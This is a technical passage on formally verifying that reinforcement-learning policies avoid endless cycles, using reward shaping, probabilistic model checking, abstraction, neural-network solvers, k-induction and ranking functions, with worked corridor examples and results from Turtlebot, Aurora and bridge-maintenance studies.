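In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) train neural policies on requirements with no deadline. In one of their environments, the agent must keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region while avoiding a blue one. It also earns ordinary rewards for visiting small purple regions.

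A program first translates the requirement into an automaton, a small graph that records which part of the task the agent has completed. A run meets the requirement if it visits one of the automaton's accepting states infinitely often, which is again a property of the form □◇G. The policy receives both the automaton's state and the environment's state as input, so it can direct the agent to the next region.

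The agent earns a reward at each visit to an accepting state. The discount depends on the number of visits, not the time between them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first visit earns 0.9, the second earns 0.81, and an agent that returns forever earns 9 in total, whether each return takes ten steps or 10,000. A slow but certain route is therefore not penalised for taking longer than a fast but risky one. Shah and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, with a suitable factor, the policy that maximises this reward meets the requirement with close to the highest possible probability.

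But an untrained agent is unlikely to complete a whole round by chance, so it rarely earns this reward. In the example, an agent trained on both this reward and the purple rewards ignored the required regions. CyclER, the paper's method, therefore also rewards partial progress. It lists the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state and the cycles that return to one. After each episode, it measures the agent's progress along each and rewards progress along the one where the agent got furthest. The agent can then earn a reward for reaching red, another for yellow and another for green. Choosing the path from experience matters because the automaton may contain impossible ones, such as a path that requires the agent to be in yellow and green at once.

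Unlike undesired cycles, the cycles that CyclER rewards pass through the stages of the task, and the agent completes one only by making progress. An agent that moves back and forth in place stays at the same stage and earns no further reward from CyclER.

In three continuous-control environments, CyclER was better than earlier reward-shaping methods at finding policies that both met the requirement and earned high ordinary rewards. The paper's abstract also claims that optimising the CyclER reward is guaranteed to lead to policies that meet the requirement with near-optimal probability.

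To combine the two goals, Shah and colleagues maximise R + λV, where R is the ordinary return and V is the return from visits to accepting states. They prove that the best policy for this sum also maximises V if λ is greater than

(R_max − R_min)/(Δ(1 − γ)).

Here R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step, and any policy that doesn't maximize V falls short of the maximum by at least Δ. If the ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, then λ must be above 10,000.

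The proof assumes that Δ is greater than zero, which can be false when policies choose actions at random, because a policy that makes a fatal mistake with a tiny probability has almost the same V as the best one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often can't tell whether the assumption holds, so there may be no way to verify that a learned policy maximises V. In practice, they adjust λ by experiment. Their theorem describes the policy with the highest combined reward, which training a neural network may not find.

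## Checking a policy with finitely many states

Training can't guarantee that a policy is free of undesired cycles, but the engineer can check the finished policy directly. If the task has finitely many states and the engineer knows which states can follow each action, a program can find every undesired cycle, including those in states that training never visited. The result holds only for the network weights that were checked, so the engineer has to repeat the check after any further training.

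### Finding closed components

With the policy held fixed, the program first builds the graph of the closed-loop system. It begins at the permitted starting states, computes the policy's action in each, and adds an arrow from that state to every state that can follow. It repeats this for each new state until none are left.

It then divides the graph into strongly connected components. Two states belong to the same component exactly when each can reach the other, so a state that shares no cycle with any other state forms its own component. A component is closed if no arrow leaves it.

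```
graph = all states reachable from the starting states
        under the policy, with an arrow to each successor
for each strongly connected component C of graph:
    if no arrow leaves C and C contains no good state:
        report C and a path from a starting state to C
```

One way to find the components is to search the graph twice. The first search follows the arrows forwards and records the order in which it finishes the states. The second takes the states in reverse order and follows the arrows backwards. The new states it reaches from each starting state form one component. Both searches handle each state and arrow a fixed number of times, so the running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

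For the five-cell corridor with the wrong arrow in cell 2, the result is:

| Component | Arrow that leaves it | Contains the goal |
|---|---|---|
| {0} | to cell 1 | no |
| {1, 2} | none | no |
| {3} | to cell 4 | no |
| {4} | none | yes |

The program reports {1, 2}, with the path 0, 1 from the first cell. If the engineer lists only cell 3 as a starting state, the graph contains only cells 3 and 4, and the program reports nothing.

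A run through a finite graph with fixed transition probabilities eventually enters a closed component with probability 1, then stays there and visits each of its states infinitely often. The run therefore keeps returning to good states forever with probability 1 if and only if every reachable closed component contains one. For a patrol with several checkpoints, every reachable closed component must contain all of them.

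If the model lists possible successors without probabilities, or if the requirement must hold on every possible run, the program instead deletes the good states and looks for any cycle among the rest, closed or not. In the slippery corridor, the policy that always moves right fails this stricter test because each cell has an arrow to itself, even though the only closed component is the goal.

### Probabilities and expected times

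The random policy that moves right from cell 2 with probability 0.1 passes the closed-component check, because its arrow from cell 2 to cell 3 means that {1, 2} is no longer closed. To find out how long the agent takes to arrive, let tₛ be the expected number of steps from cell s. Then t₃ = 1, and

t₀ = 1 + t₁, t₁ = 1 + t₂, t₂ = 1 + 0.9t₁ + 0.1t₃.

Substituting for t₁ and t₃ gives t₂ = 2 + 0.9t₂, so t₂ = 20 and t₀ = 22. The policy that always moves right needs 4 steps. The graph would have the same arrows even if the probability were one in a million, so the check must also compute times.

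Policies that choose actions at random often use a softmax output, which gives every action a positive probability in every state. A closed component without a goal can then exist only where no sequence of actions leads out of it, so almost any softmax policy passes the component check. If the engineer deploys the version that always takes the most likely action, that version needs a separate check.

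To check a deadline, the program works backwards one step at a time. The chance of arriving within k steps from a state is the average chance of arriving within k − 1 steps from the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. From cell 0, the policy with the 0.1 exit has only a 10% chance of arriving within 4 steps.

The program can also compute the probability xₛ of ever reaching the goal from state s, but it must first use the graph to find the states with no path to the goal and set their probability to 0. Suppose the policy always moves left in cell 2, and a move right from cell 3 sends the agent back to cell 2 one time in five. Then x₃ = 0.8 + 0.2x₂, while cells 1 and 2 give only x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁. Setting all three to 1 solves these equations, even though the agent can never reach the goal from cells 1 and 2. Setting x₁ and x₂ to 0 first gives the correct value, x₃ = 0.8.

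### Tools and model sizes

PRISM and Storm are model checkers, programs that perform these calculations on a model the engineer writes down. Both read the PRISM language, which describes each action by a condition, the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In the slippery corridor, the command for moving right from cell 2 is

```
[right] c=2 -> 0.8:(c'=3) + 0.2:(c'=2);
```

where c is the current cell and c' the next one. The engineer then asks for a quantity, such as the probability of eventually reaching a state labelled "goal", or sets a threshold for it.

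*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects Storm to trained neural networks. The tool builds the graph under the policy as described above, querying the network for one action per state, and passes the result to Storm. Because it uses only the network's outputs, it works with any architecture. In one test, an agent had to avoid two obstacles on a grid. Without a policy, the model for the 10 × 10 grid had 119 million transitions and Storm ran out of memory. With the policy fixed, the model had 29 million transitions and the check succeeded on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

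| Grid | States | Transitions | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 52 min | 4 min |
| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | 52 million | 65 min | 5 min |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | 89 million | 110 min | failed |

An n × n grid has n⁶ states, as expected from three positions with n² possibilities each. A machine with more memory could probably check the 12 × 12 grid. But building took 2 to 3 milliseconds per state, and at that rate a 20 × 20 grid, with 64 million states, would take about two days.

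How much the policy reduces the model depends on the task. In a taxi simulation, Gross and colleagues found that the policy reduced the model from 8,576 states to 252. On the collision grid, the number of states hardly fell, because the obstacles could still move almost anywhere.

In a later application, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checked a policy that schedules repairs for three bridges. Keeping only the actions the policy chooses cut the model from 156,579 states and 51 million transitions to 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and the whole check took 51 seconds. Under this policy, the probability of a bridge failing within 20 years was 3.5%, while the best possible policy would have avoided failure entirely. But this model couldn't reveal an endless cycle, because its state includes the year.

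The tool requires a policy without memory, but if the policy's memory is small, the engineer can include it in the state. One bit of memory at most doubles the number of states. A recurrent network's memory is not finite in this way, because it is a list of real numbers carried from step to step. Marzari and colleagues note that dividing this memory into finitely many values may scale poorly, since the number of abstract states grows exponentially with the length of the list.

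Evaluating the network one state at a time also differs from encoding the network itself in the model. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) tried encoding the network for current probabilistic model checkers, which solved almost none of the paper's problems.

### Grouping continuous states

A robot's position can take infinitely many values. Suppose the engineer divides a 10 × 10 metre room into 5 cm squares and allows twelve headings. This gives 480,000 combinations of square and heading, few enough for the tools above. But if the program follows the robot only from the centre of each square, the result isn't a proof, because elsewhere in the square the policy may choose a different action or the robot may end up in a different square.

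A sound abstraction includes an arrow from one group of states to another if some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. Every real run then follows a path through the abstract graph, so if no path reaches a group containing a dangerous state, no run reaches a dangerous state. For example, *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, a 2021 paper on aircraft collision avoidance, divides the input space into cells and uses a network verifier to find which actions the network may choose in each cell.

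*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) computes the groups step by step instead of using fixed cells. The method starts with the set of initial states and encloses everything that can follow in polyhedra, which are shapes with flat sides. It repeats this until the latest set lies within the earlier ones. The system can't reach anything new after that, so if none of the sets contains a bad state, the policy is safe for unlimited time. The method may never reach this point. If an enclosing shape touches a bad state, the result is inconclusive, because the shape may contain states that no run reaches.

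The directions of the flat sides determine whether the method succeeds. One of Bacci and colleagues' policies controls a car that follows another at a safe distance. Rectangles around the two positions and speeds were so loose that they included states where the cars crash. Octagons captured the distance between the cars, but the sets kept moving along the road and never repeated. They then chose sides that captured the distance and ignored the position on the road. With these, they proved 20 of 22 policies safe under a five-minute limit for each.

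Predicate abstraction groups states by their answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether x ≤ y. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applied it to neural policies. For each pair of groups, a solver checks whether the policy's action in some state of the first group leads to a state in the second. The researchers had to supply the questions by hand.

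*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated this choice. The program starts with a coarse grouping and looks for an abstract path to an unsafe state. If no real run follows the path, the program adds a question that rules it out and tries again. A path may be false because of the policy, since one state in a group can justify an arrow even though runs enter the group at other states, where the network chooses differently. In the paper's experiments, this was the only approach that proved any policies safe.

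Probabilities make abstraction harder because they can differ between states in the same group. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) gives each action in a group a range of probabilities and splits the group if the range is too wide. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. For the car-following task over 7 steps, the bound varied from 3.1% to 62%, depending on the shapes of the groups and the settings. A high bound may therefore reflect a coarse abstraction rather than a bad policy. Within a three-hour limit, the longest runs the method could cover were usually between 6 and 20 steps, which is too short for most questions about cycles.

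The 2026 method of Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann removes the time limit and determines whether the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state exceeds a chosen bound. Like the earlier versions, it addresses safety but not progress.

### Why coarse models invent cycles

Suppose a point moves 0.3 to the right at every step, and the engineer divides the line into cells of width 1. A point at 0.2 moves to 0.5 and stays in the first cell, while a point at 0.8 moves to 1.1 and enters the second. In the abstract graph, the first cell therefore has arrows to itself and to the second cell. The graph contains a run that stays in the first cell forever, although a real point leaves any cell within 4 steps.

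This self-loop is harmless in a safety proof because it leads to no new cell, but in a progress proof it looks exactly like an undesired cycle. The method of Bacci and colleagues depends on the abstract system returning to sets it has already covered, since this shows that no new states can be reached. The sides that worked for the car also left out its position on the road, which would show whether the car was making progress.

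The engineer can't ignore the self-loop, even though another arrow leaves the cell and the cell therefore isn't a closed component. Suppose the policy stops the point whenever it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The first cell has the same two arrows as before, but a point that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.5 and never leaves. The arrow to the next cell exists only because of other starting positions. For an abstract graph, the engineer therefore has to use the stricter test, which rejects any cycle without a good state. This test also rejects the moving point.

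Smaller cells can remove the self-loops. With cells of width 0.25, every step takes the moving point into a later cell. But the cells must be no wider than the shortest step. A robot that slows to 1 mm per step as it approaches its charger needs cells about 1 mm wide there, and each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells. Turning on the spot doesn't change the robot's position, so the cells must also separate headings.

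The program can also test whether a real run can follow the self-loop several times in a row. A real run can follow it three times, from 0 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, but not four. For a neural policy, this test means giving a solver several linked copies of the network. A ranking function, such as the moving point's remaining distance, can also show that a cycle is false.

### What the proof assumes about the environment

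Every result in this section is about a model of the task, not the task itself. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists the need for a formal model as a limitation of predicate abstraction, and COOL-MC needs one too. The engineer often writes this model separately from the training simulator, and COOL-MC doesn't check that the two agree. The model must also include every step between the network's output and the executed action. In the bridge study, if the policy chose repairs that exceeded the budget, the simulator replaced them with the first permitted action on a list. A model without that rule would describe a different closed-loop system.

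If an arrow is missing, any check can overlook a real cycle that passes through it. Extra arrows are safe in the stricter test, where they can only add cycles, but in the closed-component test they can hide a real one. Suppose the engineer isn't sure whether the corridor floor is slippery and, to be cautious, adds a small chance that the agent in cell 2 slides to the right. The component {1, 2} is then no longer closed, so the check passes a policy that will get stuck if the floor is dry.

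Expected times also depend on the probabilities themselves. If the chance of moving right from cell 2 is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the expected time from cell 0 rises from 22 steps to 202. Gross warns that the bridge model uses invented decay rates, so the 3.5% isn't an estimate for real bridges.

Small changes in the assumptions can also determine whether a proof succeeds. When Bacci and colleagues allowed errors of up to 0.05 in the car's measured distance and speed, the number of policies they could prove safe fell from 20 of 22 to 5. Marzari and colleagues list the mismatch between models and real environments as an open problem. There are also no standard benchmarks for comparing multi-step methods.

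A model is wrong if logs from the real robot contain even one step with no matching arrow in the model. Logs that match the model don't prove it is right, because a rare transition may never appear in them.

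## Checking a neural policy with a solver

The model checkers in the last section run the network once for every state. The Turtlebot's nine inputs are real numbers, so no program can try every combination of values. A solver instead treats the network's arithmetic as a set of constraints and checks a range of inputs at once. It tries either to find an input in that range for which the policy misbehaves or to prove that there is none.

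### A single query

A verification query combines the network N with a precondition P on its input and a postcondition Q on its output. P limits the search to the inputs of interest. Q describes the behaviour the engineer does not want, so it is the negation of the required property. The solver looks for an input x that satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)), with three possible outcomes:

- SAT, short for "satisfiable": the solver has found such an input and returns it as a counterexample.
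- UNSAT: no such input exists, so the property holds for every input that satisfies P.
- No answer: the solver has run out of time or memory.

Suppose the agent in the corridor can now be at any position x between 0 and 4 and moves a distance of 1 per step. Its network has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1), h₂ = max(0, x − 2), y = 1 − 2h₁ + 4h₂.

The agent moves right if y is positive and left otherwise. The output is 1 at positions 0, 1 and 3 but −1 at position 2, so this policy has the same wrong arrow as before.

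To check that the agent always moves right, the engineer sets P to 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 and Q to y ≤ 0. Each neuron is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU is linear only within each of these two cases, so the solver can handle them separately. If both neurons output 0, y is 1 and there is no counterexample. If only h₁ is active, x lies between 1 and 2 and y = 3 − 2x, which is zero or negative when x ≥ 1.5. The solver therefore reports SAT, perhaps with x = 2 as the counterexample.

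If the engineer narrows P to 3 ≤ x ≤ 4, both neurons are always active and y = 2x − 5 is at least 1. The solver then returns UNSAT, but this proof doesn't cover position 2, which the test runs from cell 3 also missed.

A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. The Turtlebot's network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, so it could have over four billion. Solvers skip most of them by first computing bounds. For example, if x is at least 3, both neurons in the corridor's network must be active, so only one case remains. But Marzari and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard and that the worst-case running time of exact methods grows exponentially with network size.

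### Linking copies of the network

To check a run of k steps, the engineer puts k copies of the network into one query and adds constraints that connect each copy's input to the previous copy's input and output. A search for a left–right cycle in the corridor needs two copies, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs y₁ and y₂:

y₁ ≤ 0, x₂ = x₁ − 1, y₂ > 0.

The agent moves left from x₁ to x₂, then right, back to x₁. Every x₁ from 1.5 up to (but not including) 2.5 satisfies these constraints. Because the policy and the corridor are deterministic, two copies are enough to prove that an endless cycle exists.

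This search for violations within k steps of a permitted starting state is called bounded model checking. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) shows that the number of variables in such a query grows only linearly with the number of steps, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. For example, twelve copies of the Turtlebot's network contain 384 hidden neurons.

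### The 780 Turtlebot policies

Amir and colleagues applied this method to 780 Turtlebot policies, 260 each trained with DDQN, Reinforce and PPO. DDQN, a refinement of DQN, learns action values, while Reinforce and PPO adjust the policy directly. For each algorithm, they trained from 52 random seeds and kept five versions of the policy from different points in each run.

Six queries in Marabou, an exact solver for neural networks, tested each policy. Three concerned collisions in a single step. They placed an obstacle within 18.5 cm of the robot, straight ahead or 30° to one side, and left the robot enough room to turn. The policy failed if it could still choose to drive forward. The other three concerned cycles in place: alternating left and right turns, a full turn to the left, and a full turn to the right.

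The main difficulty in checking several steps is predicting the robot's next sensor readings. Without a map, the readings before a forward move don't determine the readings after it. Turning on the spot is easier to encode, because the robot's seven distance sensors are 30° apart and each turn is also 30°. If the readings from left to right are l₁, …, l₇, a right turn changes them to l₂, …, l₈, so six readings shift one place and only l₈ is new. Amir and colleagues call this a sliding window. The target's distance stays the same, and its angle changes by 30°.

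To check for alternating turns, the query contains two copies of the network. It requires the policy to choose "right" for the readings l₁, …, l₇ and "left" for l₂, …, l₈. The left turn restores the original readings and completes the cycle.

For a full turn, the query contains twelve copies of the policy that all choose the same direction. The copies have 108 inputs in total, but only 14 unknown numbers determine them. Twelve are distances, which determine all the sensor readings because the robot faces only twelve headings. The other two are the target's distance and initial angle. Amir and colleagues stress that matching the angles makes the policies easier to check but doesn't cause the cycles, which can also occur with other angles.

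| Algorithm | Cycle | Found | Proved absent | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | Alternating turns | 260 | 0 | 0 |
| | Full turn left | 56 | 77 | 127 |
| | Full turn right | 56 | 61 | 143 |
| Reinforce | Alternating turns | 145 | 115 | 0 |
| | Full turn left | 5 | 185 | 70 |
| | Full turn right | 120 | 97 | 43 |
| PPO | Alternating turns | 214 | 45 | 1 |
| | Full turn left | 26 | 198 | 36 |
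| | Full turn right | 30 | 198 | 32 |

Marabou found an alternating cycle in 619 of the 780 policies. No algorithm was best at avoiding every kind of cycle. PPO policies rarely made full turns but alternated more often than Reinforce policies, which had a strong bias towards full turns to the right.

Only two policies, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. The collision checks ruled out 752 policies, and the cycle checks ruled out 26 of the remaining 28. One of the two that passed would drive forward with an obstacle just over 42 cm ahead. The other needed at least 88 cm of clear space, so it could fail to reach a target close to an obstacle.

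One-step queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes and twelve-step queries a few hours. Of the 4,680 queries, 9.6% reached the 12-hour limit. All of these concerned full turns, and about 29% of full-turn queries timed out. The full-turn figure for DDQN is especially uncertain because about half of its queries had no answer. Amir and colleagues report full turns in 44.8% of the answered queries, but the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 73%, depending on the missing results.

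A cycle that was "proved absent" can also still occur if the network's action scores are close. The network scores each action, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the highest score exceeded the others by a set margin, so a policy that turns back and forth with a smaller lead would pass the check. They used margins to compare the algorithms fairly, since the algorithms' scores have different scales. For alternating turns, the margin was about 0.02 for DDQN, 0.95 for Reinforce and 2.4 for PPO.

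The same thing can happen in the corridor. If the query requires y to be at least 0.5 away from zero, the reported cycles cover only starting positions from 1.75 to 2.25, although the agent also cycles from 1.6. An engineer who wants to certify one policy, rather than compare several, should set this margin to zero.

### From the solver to the robot

Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a real Turtlebot and confirmed that the ones the solver had flagged were flawed. A simulated example shows why ordinary tests can miss such cycles. In one arrangement of obstacles, the robot turns right and left endlessly, but with one more obstacle 30° to its left, it reaches the target under the same policy.

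Longer training didn't reliably remove the cycles. The researchers kept five versions of the policy from each seed, so they could see whether a policy that was free of full turns later lost this property. Counting both turning directions across the 52 seeds, this happened 21 times for DDQN, 10 times for Reinforce and once for PPO, which fits PPO's limit on the size of each update. The success rate would not have revealed these losses, since every version had succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes.

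Gradient search looks for violations using less computation than a solver. It starts from one input and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score of the unwanted action. Amir and colleagues compared the two only on the collision queries, because they considered gradient search inadequate for checks over several steps. Gradient search found 1,421 violations and the solver found 2,126.

| Algorithm | Gradient search | Solver |
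|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 405 | 765 |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 |
| PPO | 345 | 600 |

The gradient search made one attempt per query, starting at the centre of the permitted range and making 40 adjustments. More attempts from other starting points might have found some of the violations it missed. But gradient search can't prove that no violations exist, however long it runs.

### Proofs for runs of any length

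Bounded model checking can't prove that good states will keep recurring, because a violation may need more than k steps or lie more than k steps from the start. In 2021, Amir, Schapira and Katz addressed this with whiRL 2.0, a tool that uses k-induction. To check □◇G, the requirement that a good state recur forever, the tool searches for k consecutive bad states:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

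Here T(x, x′) means the closed-loop system can go from x to x′ in one step, so T includes a copy of the network. G(x) means x is a good state. The query doesn't require x₁ to be a permitted starting state, or even a reachable one.

An UNSAT result proves that every infinite run contains infinitely many good states. If an infinite run contained only finitely many, every state after the last good one would be bad, and any k consecutive states from that part of the run would satisfy the query. UNSAT means that no such sequence exists, so the run can't exist either.

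A SAT result may be inconclusive, as the original five-cell corridor shows. If the policy always moves right, cells 0, 1, 2 and 3 are four bad states in a row. The query is therefore SAT for k = 4, although the agent always reaches the goal. For k = 5, the query is UNSAT, which proves the requirement.

For some policies, increasing k never makes the query UNSAT. Suppose the policy has the wrong arrow in cell 2 but the agent always starts in cell 3. The sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, … satisfies the query for every k, even though no real run enters those cells. The engineer can fix this with an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system never leaves. Here, cells 3 and 4 form an invariant. Restricting the search to these cells makes the query UNSAT for k = 2.

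The method also fails for the robot that may start at any distance from its charger, because no single deadline covers all its runs.

Because bounded model checking can refute a requirement and k-induction can prove one, whiRL 2.0 alternates between them. If neither gives a definite answer, it raises k by one and tries again until it reaches a time limit.

Amir, Schapira and Katz used the tool on Aurora, the neural controller that sets a computer's sending rate. Its network has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 48 neurons. The first requirement was that Aurora eventually raise its rate if network conditions remain excellent, with short delays and no lost data. Earlier work had shown that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate under these conditions, so a check of single decisions would reject it. With k = 2, the solver proved within a few seconds that Aurora never makes two decisions in a row under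 these conditions without raising the rate.

The second requirement was that Aurora eventually lower its rate if it keeps sending data at least twice as fast as the data arrives. This proof needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours on a desktop computer. Five copies of the network have 240 hidden neurons, compared with 96 for two copies. As with the Turtlebot, a sliding window reduced the size of the query, from 150 different numbers over the five steps to 42. Neither result applies if conditions change, for example by alternating between excellent and poor.

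An engineer who uses a ready-made query should check whether it excludes cycles. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) describes a checking tool called Reinfier and gives a sample script for liveness whose precondition assumes that no state repeats. An agent that alternates between two bad states would pass this check for any k above 2, because every run of that length repeats a state and is therefore excluded. Catching such cycles would need a separate query. The k-induction query has no such precondition, so it covers runs with and without repeated states.

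### Searching for a cycle of any shape

The Turtlebot queries specify the order of the turns in advance, but Hosseini and colleagues describe a search that does not specify the actions. The solver looks for a run of at most k steps that never reaches a good state and ends in a state it has already visited, which is the lasso from the discussion of liveness. If the environment's model covers forward moves, the search can also find a run in which the robot keeps driving round a pillar.

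The method also works for policies with memory. It requires the policy and the environment to be piecewise linear, meaning made up of linear pieces, as a ReLU is. A robot's position after a turn and a forward move depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, so the engineer would have to approximate these functions with linear pieces.

The search also needs an exact encoding. Faster methods calculate a lower and an upper bound for each variable after each step, which gives a box containing every state reachable at that step. The boxes for steps 3 and 7 may overlap even if no run is in the same state at both steps. Treating the overlap as a cycle would produce the same kind of false alarm as a coarse grid.

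If the lasso search finds nothing within k steps, the answer is "unknown". To prove that every run eventually reaches the goal, Hosseini and colleagues check whether every run reaches it within k steps.

A lasso search also can't detect a failure in which no state repeats, as when the robot keeps halving its distance to a point one metre short of its charger. An invariant can detect this failure, because a robot that starts more than one metre from the charger always stays more than one metre away, where no state is good.

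Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for the systems they study, no algorithm can always determine whether a requirement with no time limit is met. Any tool for checking such requirements must therefore leave some questions unanswered, even with unlimited computing time.

### Network size and number of steps in 2026

In a July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues still classify Marabou and similar solvers as step-wise tools, so the engineer has to add the links between steps. The survey compares tools on one-step queries about small policies for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. As the number of queries grew, methods that calculate bounds consistently outperformed exact solvers. The survey describes scalability as the dominant bottleneck for checks over several steps.

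Transformers, the networks behind language models, are even harder to check. Marzari and colleagues point out that two basic transformer operations, attention and softmax, aren't piecewise linear, and that existing methods struggle to scale to these networks. The solver checks used on the Turtlebot therefore aren't yet practical for the language-model agents in *DeLoop*.

Newer tools can handle more steps when the engineer supplies equations for the environment and a limited set of starting states. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) introduced CLIPPER, which calculates a box around all the states the system can be in after each step. If the boxes are too loose to prove the requirement, CLIPPER splits them or checks the two cases of a ReLU separately.

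Every run from the chosen starting states must enter a goal region within the time limit and avoid unsafe states. Proving this also rules out endless cycles on the way to the goal, but only from those starting states. The method was tested on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps.

The table gives results for five of the problems. OVERTVerify is an older tool that encodes the network exactly, and CORA is an established tool that encloses the reachable states in more flexible shapes.

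| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 111 s | 60 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 16,348 s | 13 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | not supported | no result |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no result | not supported | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no result | not supported | no result |

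CLIPPER produced results for 10 of the 12 problems, more than any other tool tested. It proved six of the eight requirements that hold. In the other four of the ten, the requirement was false and CLIPPER only calculated the reachable states. None of the tools solved the quadrotor or docking problem. Docking has only four state variables, so the number of variables alone doesn't determine difficulty.

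Fifty steps is far more than Aurora's five, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The proofs for Aurora start from any state and apply to infinite runs, while CLIPPER's start from a chosen region and end at the time limit. If CLIPPER's boxes are too loose, it can also return no verdict on a correct policy.

### What a passed check leaves open

The Turtlebot checks leave out cycles with a forward move. They also leave out some cycles in which the robot turns in place, because the queries require at least 20 cm of free space in every direction the sensors cover. For example, they don't cover a robot that turns endlessly with a wall 15 cm to its left. The printed constraints for alternating turns also don't wrap the target's angle round from 1 to 0, so they leave out a robot whose two headings lie on either side of that jump. The full-turn queries don't have this gap, because a robot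 that turns all the way round passes through every heading and the query can begin at a suitable one.

A second limitation is that the checks leave out randomness. Reinforce and PPO train policies that choose actions at random according to learned probabilities, but for the checks, Amir and colleagues made these policies always take the highest-scoring action. The results don't carry over directly to a robot that still chooses at random after deployment. A random choice may break a cycle that the solver found, and a policy that passed could still alternate for a long time by chance. The solver can show that a sequence of actions is possible but not how likely it is.

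Sensor noise can break an exact cycle, but it might also keep the robot turning when its policy has no exact cycle, by pushing the policy back and forth between two decisions. The engineer can include noise by letting each reading differ from its expected value by up to, say, 1 cm. An UNSAT answer then holds for all noise within that limit. But a full-turn query would have 84 separate distance readings instead of 12, so it would probably take longer. A SAT answer would also be weaker evidence that the robot can keep turning indefinitely, because the noise that keeps it turning for twelve steps may not occur again.

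Finally, the encoded transitions may not match the real ones. If each turn is 29° instead of 30°, twelve turns cover only 348° and the robot doesn't return to its original heading. Each sensor would also point slightly to one side of the direction encoded in the query, so it may point past the edge of an obstacle. The engineer can test a counterexample by placing the robot in that situation, but can't test a proof this way because it covers infinitely many situations. The engineer can instead measure the real turns and widen the constraints to include them, but this makes queries slower and produces more counterexamples that the robot will never encounter.

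## Proving progress with a ranking function

The solver proofs for Aurora needed up to five linked copies of its network, and a full turn of the Turtlebot needed twelve. An engineer can avoid linking copies by finding a ranking function, which assigns each state a number that falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the agent reaches the goal. The engineer then has to check only single steps, but the result holds for runs of any length.

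### A number that falls at every step

Let V(s) be the number attached to state s. Suppose that V is never negative, and that for some fixed d > 0

V(s′) ≤ V(s) − d

whenever s is not a goal state and s′ can follow it. Every run from a state s₀ then reaches the goal within V(s₀)/d steps.

To prove this, suppose a run has made n steps, all from states outside the goal. Each step lowered V by at least d, so V is now at most V(s₀) − nd. Since V can't be negative, n is at most V(s₀)/d.

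The same condition rules out every cycle outside the goal. A cycle ends in the state where it began, so V would have to be both lower than at the start and equal to it, which is impossible. The argument doesn't depend on the cycle's length or actions, so nobody has to list patterns in advance.

In the five-cell corridor, the natural choice is V = 4 − c, where c is the cell number.

| Cell | V now | V after a step, always right | V after a step, left in cell 2 |
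|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the policy that always moves right, V falls by 1 at every step, which proves that the agent arrives within 4 steps. Under the faulty policy, V rises from 2 to 3 in cell 2. No other V would work for that policy, because V(1) and V(2) would each have to exceed the other by at least d, which is impossible.

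A rise in one particular V doesn't prove a cycle. The policy that turns back once in cell 2 raises 4 − c when it does so, yet it always reaches the goal. Proving that it arrives requires a V that depends on its memory bit as well as the cell, such as the number of steps left, which counts down 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 from cell 0. For every deterministic policy that always reaches the goal, the number of steps left is a ranking function with d = 1. The difficulty is finding a V that someone can write down and check without already knowing how long every run takes.

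A ranking function's value must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step. If a robot halves its distance to a point one metre short of its charger at each step, it keeps getting closer to the charger, but by less each time, so its distance to the charger isn't a ranking function. If the robot instead moves one metre towards the charger per step, the distance in metres is a ranking function from any starting distance, although k-induction fails in this case.

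For a task that never ends, such as a patrol, V must fall in every state that is not good, but it may rise again once the agent reaches a good one. The proof then shows that the agent will always reach another good state.

### Programs and stable controllers

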